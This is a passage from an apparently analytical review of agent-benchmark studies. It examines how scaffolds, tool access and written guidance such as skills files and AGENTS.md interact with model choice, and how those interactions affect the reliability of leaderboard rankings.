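Each scaffold also failed in its own way with both models. Goose mostly made reasoning errors, OpenHands-SDK had problems with verification and hit its turn limit, and OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out. Vats and Golev attribute these patterns to the scaffolds, and the agreement between models supports this interpretation. In factorial terms, these are main effects of the scaffold with no obvious interaction, although a comparison of only two models is unlikely to reveal one.

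The cost per correct answer also varied widely in the GAIA study. At Level 2, it was $0.23 for Gemini with the two-phase scaffold, the most accurate combination, and $1.20 for Sonnet with the three-role scaffold. Starace calculated these costs from the logs, which omit some of the providers' charges for search.

ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with about 9 for the three-role scaffold and 6 for the two-phase one. Some of this difference probably comes from the tools, since an agent with a browser may need several actions to do what one search call does.

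Starace also reports that agents recovered from tool errors more often with the structured scaffolds. The average recovery rates at Level 2 were 38% for ReAct, 57% for three roles and 51% for two phases. But the 57% average counts each model equally, including Haiku, which had only one run with an error and recovered from it. The other three models that had errors in the three-role scaffold recovered at almost the same rates as with ReAct.

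| Model | ReAct | Three-role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | 29% | 29% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 33% |

These figures give little reason to think that the rater helps agents recover from errors.

### Generalist and specialist scaffolds

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for the same kind of interaction in the results of 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers a range of agent benchmarks. For most benchmarks, HAL has scores from both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark.

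On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching from the generalist scaffold to one designed for web research helped some models and hurt others. In the strongest cases on other benchmarks, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

The mixed results on GAIA could partly be noise. HAL uses 165 GAIA questions and rarely repeats a run, so the difference between two scores for one model can have a standard error of up to 5.5 points.

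Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. They first predicted scores, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the cost of the run, then added either the models or the scaffolds to the regression. Adding the scaffolds improved the fit more. But stronger models often cost more, so including cost already accounts for some of the difference between models. The result also depends on which scaffolds and models are in the data. Gundlach and colleagues note that a baseline without tools would have made many of the other scaffolds look far better.

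This regression has no interaction terms either, so it measures how much scaffolds matter on average, not whether they suit some models better than others. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that joint development may explain such a fit, since Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adapt the scaffold to Claude. Testing this would require running other companies' models in Claude Code to see whether they gain less from it than Claude does.

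### When an interaction changes the ranking

An interaction doesn't always change which model is better, which is all many leaderboard readers want to know. With two models and two scaffolds, the order changes between scaffolds only if half the interaction is larger than the average difference between the models. At Level 2 of GAIA, with faults counted as failures, Haiku and Gemini have an interaction of 31 points, but Gemini leads with both scaffolds, by 33 points with the three-role one and by 64 with the two-phase one.

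Changing the scaffold reorders models more easily when they are similar in strength. When faulty runs are excluded, GPT-5.5 ranks first with the ReAct scaffold, Opus with the three-role scaffold and Gemini with the two-phase scaffold. When faulty runs are counted as failures, Opus ranks third with every scaffold, and only GPT-5.5 and Gemini change places. The top model therefore depends on the scaffold either way, but Opus's rank does so only when faulty runs are excluded.

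Hardy and colleagues estimated how often this kind of reordering is likely to occur by fitting their mixed-effects model to 29,923 runs from HAL. These are the estimated standard deviations, in log-odds, of the relevant terms.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Effect on the ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.78 | The differences that a ranking should show |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | None, if every model uses the same scaffolds |
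| Model × benchmark | 0.52 | Changes the order between benchmarks |
| Model × scaffold, on all benchmarks | 0.36 | Changes the order between scaffolds |
| Model × scaffold, on one benchmark | 0.55 | Changes the order between scaffolds |
| Model × task | 0.88 | Averages out over many tasks |
| Scaffold × task | 1.03 | None, if every model uses the same scaffolds and tasks |

The first two rows are almost equal, which casts doubt on the claim that scaffolds matter more than models. The scaffold figure is also very uncertain (interval 0.06 to 1.74) because there are only 13 scaffolds, most of which appear on a single benchmark. The last row suggests that scaffolds can change which tasks an agent solves even when they barely change its total score.

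### Why more tasks don't remove the problem

Suppose a benchmark has t tasks and runs every model on all of them in k scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues define the reliability of the resulting ranking as

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/k + V_E/(tk))

V_M is the variance between models, averaged over tasks and scaffolds. V_MT and V_MS are the variances of the model × task and model × scaffold interactions, and V_E is the remaining random variance. A reliability of 1 means that the models would rank in the same order with any other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind, and a value near 0 means that the scores contain almost no information about that order.

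The formula omits the main effect of the scaffold because a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves the models' order unchanged. The model × scaffold term is divided only by the number of scaffolds. With one scaffold, the term stays at full size no matter how many tasks are added, because the models that suit that scaffold have the same advantage on every task.

The standard deviations in the table give a rough example for a typical benchmark. Within a single benchmark, the model and model × benchmark terms both count as real differences between models, so V_M is 0.78² + 0.52² = 0.88. Similarly, V_MS is 0.36² + 0.55² = 0.43. V_MT is 0.77, and the logistic model fixes V_E at 3.29.

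| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.84 |

Going from 100 tasks to an unlimited number adds only 0.02, while spreading the same 100 runs over four scaffolds adds 0.19. This assumes the scaffolds are a fair sample of those the reader cares about. Four variants of the same loop would probably add much less.

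Hardy and colleagues estimate reliabilities of 0.148 to 0.841 for the nine HAL benchmarks with the scaffolds actually used. With unlimited tasks, none would rise by more than about 0.10. The lowest, for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, would rise only to 0.153.

They also estimate how well the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimate is 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the agreement there could be anywhere from almost none to moderate.

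Such wide intervals are unsurprising, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and many models ran in only one of them. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so it gives almost no direct evidence about which models suit which scaffold.

Reliability can also be low because the models on a leaderboard are all about equally good. V_M is then small, and even a modest interaction can reorder them. The same benchmark and scaffolds could rank a more varied group of models reliably.

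The scaffold is not a source of error when the reader wants to compare complete systems. A company that has settled on one coding scaffold needs to know which model works best in it, so the fit between the two is part of what it wants to measure. Hardy and colleagues estimate reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing models in the scaffold that people will use, or in several scaffolds to find a model's highest performance.

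## Published studies that vary guidance and tools

In the invented shop table, code execution added 20 points without a hint and 50 with one. Few published studies could detect an interaction like this, because most vary only the guidance or only the tools. A large 2026 study varies both but doesn't test the agent with guidance and tools together.

### Fifteen data-engineering tasks in three conditions

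García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, tested 16 configurations of open-weight language models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Eleven of the configurations use Qwen models, including three models tested at two levels of numerical precision. The 15 tasks come from a project on city and public-transport data, and a hidden checker tests the files the model produces.

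In the first condition, the model gets only the prompt and must write all its files in a single response. The second adds a summary of the input files, with details such as column names, data types and the first three rows. The third replaces the summary with a workspace where the model can read, write and edit files, run commands and decide when to submit. Each configuration attempted each task five times per condition, for a total of 3,600 attempts. The table leaves out the three higher-precision Qwen configurations.

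| Model | Prompt only | Prompt and summary | Tools | Gain from tools over prompt only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 4.0% | 8.0% | 10.7% | +6.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 12.0% | 21.3% | 77.3% | +65.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 28.0% | 32.0% | 80.0% | +52.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 62.7% | 77.3% | 98.7% | +36.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 42.7% | 61.3% | 93.3% | +50.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 72.0% | 86.7% | 96.0% | +24.0 |
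| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 62.7% | 76.0% | 97.3% | +34.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 65.3% | 81.3% | 93.3% | +28.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 38.7% | 49.3% | 76.0% | +37.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 52.0% | 70.7% | 81.3% | +29.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.0% | 26.7% | 48.0% | +28.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 18.7% | 38.7% | 34.7% | +16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 1.3% | −6.7 |

In a regression on all 16 configurations, the average gain over the prompt alone was 10 points for the summary (95% interval 1 to 19) and 32 points for tools (20 to 43). The gain from tools clearly depends on the model. The 2B model gained little because it often failed to follow the tool-calling format, while Qwen 3.6 27B had less room to improve. The 4B model had neither problem and gained 65 points (47 to 83). The regression has no model × tools term, so the evidence for this interaction comes from comparing the models' separate gains, but the 59-point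 difference between the 2B and 4B models' gains is too large to attribute to chance.

These results are about small models. For calibration, the researchers also ran a much larger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, once per task, and it passed all 15 tasks from the prompt alone.

The intervals come from resampling whole tasks. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that intervals calculated over attempts would typically be about 1.5 times narrower. The interval for the 4B model with tools is 57% to 93%, while a Wilson interval that treats its 75 attempts as independent would be 67% to 85%. With 15 tasks, even the wider interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

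The gains also varied widely between tasks. One task is to turn a file of museums and other places of interest into a clean table. The eleven Qwen configurations passed 0% of attempts with the prompt alone, 11% with the summary and 82% with tools, apparently because a model has to run its converter to see what is wrong with the output. Another task is to write a database query that the agent can't run because it has no network access. On this task, the eight lower-precision Qwen models scored 15%, 37.5% and 35% under the same three conditions, so tools did no better than the summary. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that tools help most when the agent can check its work by running it. They treat this as a hypothesis because the tasks differ in many other ways.

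Runs with tools also used far more computation. The median attempt by those eight models used about 110,000 tokens with tools and 2,100 with the prompt alone. When the researchers added token count to the regression, the estimated effect of tools rose from 32 to 37 points, and they concluded that the gain isn't just a result of generating more text. This control is limited because token count is itself an outcome of the run. An agent that gets stuck keeps writing, so long runs tend to be failures, and the regression can't show how well a model without tools would do with more tokens. A fairer test would let that model redraft its answer until it had used as many tokens as the agent. This would probably change little on the places-of-interest task, because all 55 attempts from the prompt alone failed.

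### The missing cell

García-Carrasco and colleagues call the difference between the second and third conditions the "interaction gain", meaning interaction with a workspace, not a statistical interaction. The third condition both adds tools and removes the summary, so the difference isn't a simple effect of either. The 2 × 2 table below shows the pooled scores of the eight lower-precision Qwen models.

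| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 43.7% | 80.8% |
| Summary | 55.5% | Not run |

The summary adds 11.8 points without tools, but measuring its effect with tools would require the fourth cell. The effect would probably be smaller, because an agent with tools can open the input files and read the column names. Tool access therefore provides some of the same guidance as the summary, much as search and compiler feedback overlap in the Lean study.

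These are some scores the fourth cell could produce.

| Score with both | Interaction (points) | Interaction (log-odds) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | +5.4 | +1.98 | The summary and tools are complementary |
| 92.6% | 0 | +0.62 | Their separate gains add up in percentage points |
| 87.1% | −5.5 | 0 | Their separate gains add up in log-odds |
| 80.8% | −11.8 | −0.47 | The summary adds nothing once the agent has tools |
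| 75% | −17.6 | −0.81 | The summary gets in the way of an agent with tools |

The existing cells already determine the sign of the interaction for the five larger Qwen models. For each of them, the separate gains from guidance and tools add up to more than 100%, so the interaction in percentage points must be negative whatever the result in the fourth cell. For the 4B and 9B models, it could be positive or negative. If a future study found that guidance and tools substitute for each other only in stronger models, the 100% ceiling could fully explain that result.

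One task, linking each place of interest to its nearest transport stop, depends on knowing the names and order of the coordinate fields. From a starting rate of at least 22%, the summary alone added 62 points and tools alone added 69. Adding both gains to the starting rate would predict a score of at least 153%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the interaction is −53 points or lower. On this task, either the summary or the tools can largely replace the other.

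A different task may show the reverse. When asked to write a script that validates other files, the Qwen models passed 51% of attempts with the prompt alone and 25% with the summary. Among the eight lower-precision models, crashes rose from 8 to 16 in 40 attempts. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that knowing the inputs led models to attempt code they couldn't test. An agent with tools could find and fix those crashes, so the summary might not hurt its results and might even improve them. Averaging results across the two tasks would hide both patterns.

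Running the fourth cell for every configuration would take 1,200 more attempts. The researcher could start with just the models that scored between 48% and 81% with tools, since the larger Qwen models already solve nearly everything. The 15 tasks would still limit precision. The summary's average effect without tools has a margin of about ±9 points, and with a similar margin 81% would be hard to tell from 87%. It would therefore also help to count how often the agent opens the input files. If it stops opening them when it has the summary, the summary has replaced some tool use even if the score doesn't change.

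### Expert knowledge with and without execution

*ScienceAgentBench* (2024) did run all the cells, with models that are now old. Each of its 102 tasks, taken from published research in four fields, is to write a program that analyses scientific data. The guidance is up to three pieces of knowledge per task from an expert in the field. The study tested five models with and without this guidance in three frameworks, one of which didn't let them run code. These success rates are averages over the five models, calculated from the published cells.

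| Framework | Without knowledge | With knowledge | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response, no execution | 10.6% | 11.4% | +0.8 |
| Self-debug: run the program, see the result, revise | 21.4% | 23.1% | +1.8 |
| OpenHands: Python, command line and web browser | 12.8% | 15.5% | +2.7 |

The paper discusses knowledge and frameworks separately, but it reports enough cells to estimate their interaction. Expert knowledge adds 1.0 point more with self-debug than without execution. The margin of error on that difference is roughly ±6 points if the cells are treated as independent, so we can't tell from this study whether guidance and execution replace each other, work better together or add up. Each task's score is also the best of three runs, so the gains would differ for an agent with one try.

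Supplied knowledge lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 1 point without execution but raised it by 8 points in OpenHands. GPT-4o was the only model to look up more about that knowledge in the browser, which could explain why the knowledge helped it more in OpenHands. But the difference between these two effects is the largest of ten such differences (five models in two frameworks), and a gap of nine tasks out of 102 could be chance.

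The expert knowledge sometimes caused new errors. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't run its code, the knowledge raised its success rate from 17.7% to 21.6% but lowered the share of its programs that ran at all from 51.0% to 41.2%. The experts often named specialist software that the models used incorrectly. Claude gained only 2 points from the knowledge with self-debug, compared with 4 without execution, although such advice should help an agent more when it can run its code and fix the errors.

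### Skills across 18 agents

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills, the reusable instruction files described earlier, in a much larger study, *SkillsBench*. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that experts had selected for each task, and made three attempts per cell. The average score rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

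This study crosses every guidance condition with every agent, but its main results only describe how the gains differ between agents and don't include a test of the interaction. Three of the models ran both in OpenHands and in their own maker's harness, so their gains can be compared between harnesses with the model held fixed.

| Model | Gain from skills in OpenHands | Gain from skills in the maker's harness |
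|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +15.8 | +19.7 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +11.1 | +18.2 (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +19.0 | +24.8 (Gemini CLI) |

All three models gained more in their maker's harness. With only three attempts per task, any one of these differences of 4 to 7 points could be noise, although all three are in the same direction. They also don't isolate the effect of tool access, because a harness controls how the agent finds and reads skills as well as which tools it has.

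The skills mix guidance with tools, since many contain scripts the agent can run. Working scripts were common in the skills that helped most. On one task, skills raised the average pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4%. A useful extra condition would keep the written instructions but remove the scripts.

The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much skills help on other tasks. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions, so the benchmark favours tasks where skills matter. They also did not compare the skills with other text of equal length. The studies by Yang and Fan and by Huang made this comparison and found little or no benefit from the skills they tested. But length alone is unlikely to explain gains this large, and skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered scores by 8 to 12 points in the three configurations where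 Li and colleagues tested them.

Results from different editions of this benchmark aren't directly comparable. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) describes an earlier version with 86 tasks and seven configurations. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the current set has 87 tasks, of which 79 were also in an earlier set of 86, and some of those shared tasks have changed.

### Instruction files for code repositories

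Programmers often add a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to a project to tell coding agents how the project is organised and how to test it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested such files on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted each task once with no file, once with a file written by a language model and once with the developers' file.

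| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files added 2.4 points (p = 0.21) and the generated files took away about 2 (p = 0.37). The tests pool the four agents, so any claim that the effect depends on the model is again only an inference. The weakest model gained 7.9 points from the developers' files and the strongest lost 2.9, a difference of 10.8 points with a margin of error of about ±16, assuming the four scores are independent.

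An agent can read a repository's documentation through its tools, so an instruction file may repeat what the agent would find anyway. In a further experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the documentation and reran three of the agents. Generated instruction files then raised these agents' scores by 2.7 points on average, compared with almost nothing when the documentation was in place. This is consistent with guidance mattering more when the tools can't reach the same information. The experiment is well designed, but each score comes from single attempts and an interaction of about 3 points is well within the noise, so the result isn't firm.

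In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also tested two ways of delivering guidance. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex attempted 17, with each task run three times per condition.

| Guidance | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Files the agent can open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

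Khatri tested the effect of guidance within each agent and found none, but didn't test whether that effect differed between agents. In two of the three repositories, the files that agents could open held 10 to 18 times as much text as the original, so the last row changes the content of the guidance as well as its delivery. The study is also small, and Khatri estimated from a simulation that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

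Its inspection of near misses is more informative. In the four that Khatri describes, the agent had made a faulty design or coding decision that no fact in an instruction file would have fixed.

### Which models gain most from guidance

One claim is that guidance helps weaker models most, because it tells them things that stronger models already know or can work out. Another, which seems to contradict the first, is that only capable models can use guidance, because following expert advice takes skill.

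*SkillsBench* offers the broadest evidence. The table groups its 18 configurations by their score without skills, with gains calculated from the published rates.

| Configurations | Average without skills | Gain (points) | Gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest six | 23.5% | +17.2 | +0.80 |
| Middle six | 33.2% | +19.2 | +0.80 |
| Highest six | 45.0% | +13.4 | +0.55 |

The highest group gained least, which is consistent with the first claim. But the weakest configuration, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had the smallest gain of all, rising only from 16.0% to 20.1%. Across all 18 configurations, the correlation between the score without skills and the gain is almost zero (−0.03). Without Flash Lite it is −0.33, so the apparent support for the first claim depends on whether one weak model is included. Li and colleagues also point out that a small model with skills can match a larger one without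 them. That is useful for someone choosing a cheap agent, but it doesn't show that the small model gains more, because the larger one may gain just as much.

The other studies give mixed evidence. In the data-engineering study, the summary added an average of 5.8 points for the three smallest Qwen models and 15.5 for the five larger ones, which favours the second claim. The gains are much closer in log-odds, at 0.54 and 0.77. In *ScienceAgentBench*, expert knowledge barely changed the scores of two Llama models and added about 3 points for the three models that generally scored higher. But OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested, lost 1 to 3 points when given expert knowledge.

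*Cybench* weakly supports the first claim. When its security tasks were divided into subtasks, Llama 3.1 405B solved three more tasks and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer. Stanford CRFM reports these scores separately, so the interaction, a difference of only four tasks, is again an inference. Even with subtasks, the eight models solved between two and seven of the 40 tasks, so most of the benchmark cannot show any difference. Repeated runs would help a little. A later study, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), averages three runs on each of 39 *Cybench* challenges.

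Both claims can be true in percentage points even if guidance raises every model's log-odds of success by the same amount. Suppose guidance always adds 2 to the log-odds, and the stronger model starts with log-odds 3 higher than the weaker one's on every task.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 50% → 88% (+38) | 95% → 99% (+4) |
| Hard task | 2% → 12% (+10) | 27% → 73% (+46) |

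The weaker model gains far more on the easy task, where the stronger one is near the ceiling, but the stronger model gains far more on the hard task, where the weaker one is near the floor. A researcher who tested only easy tasks and one who tested only hard tasks would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model gains more. A benchmark with both kinds could show almost any pattern, depending on the mix.

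The claims may also describe real differences in how models use guidance. If strong models already know what the guidance contains, they should gain less from it even on tasks they often fail. Weak models should also gain less if they can't follow the guidance, even when they have plenty of room to improve. Flash Lite may be an example, since its gain is small in log-odds too (0.28). But Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 41.1% without skills, has nearly the same gain in log-odds (0.29), so weakness can't be the only reason for a small gain.

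A direct test would compare models on tasks that each solves about half the time without guidance. Those tasks would differ from model to model. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six had mixed results for one agent while the other always passed or always failed. If each model has its own task set, the guidance may be better for one set than for another. Running every model on the same tasks, across a wide range of difficulty, avoids this problem. The researcher can then use separate unguided runs to measure how hard each task is for each model, and compare gains where the models start from similar success rates.
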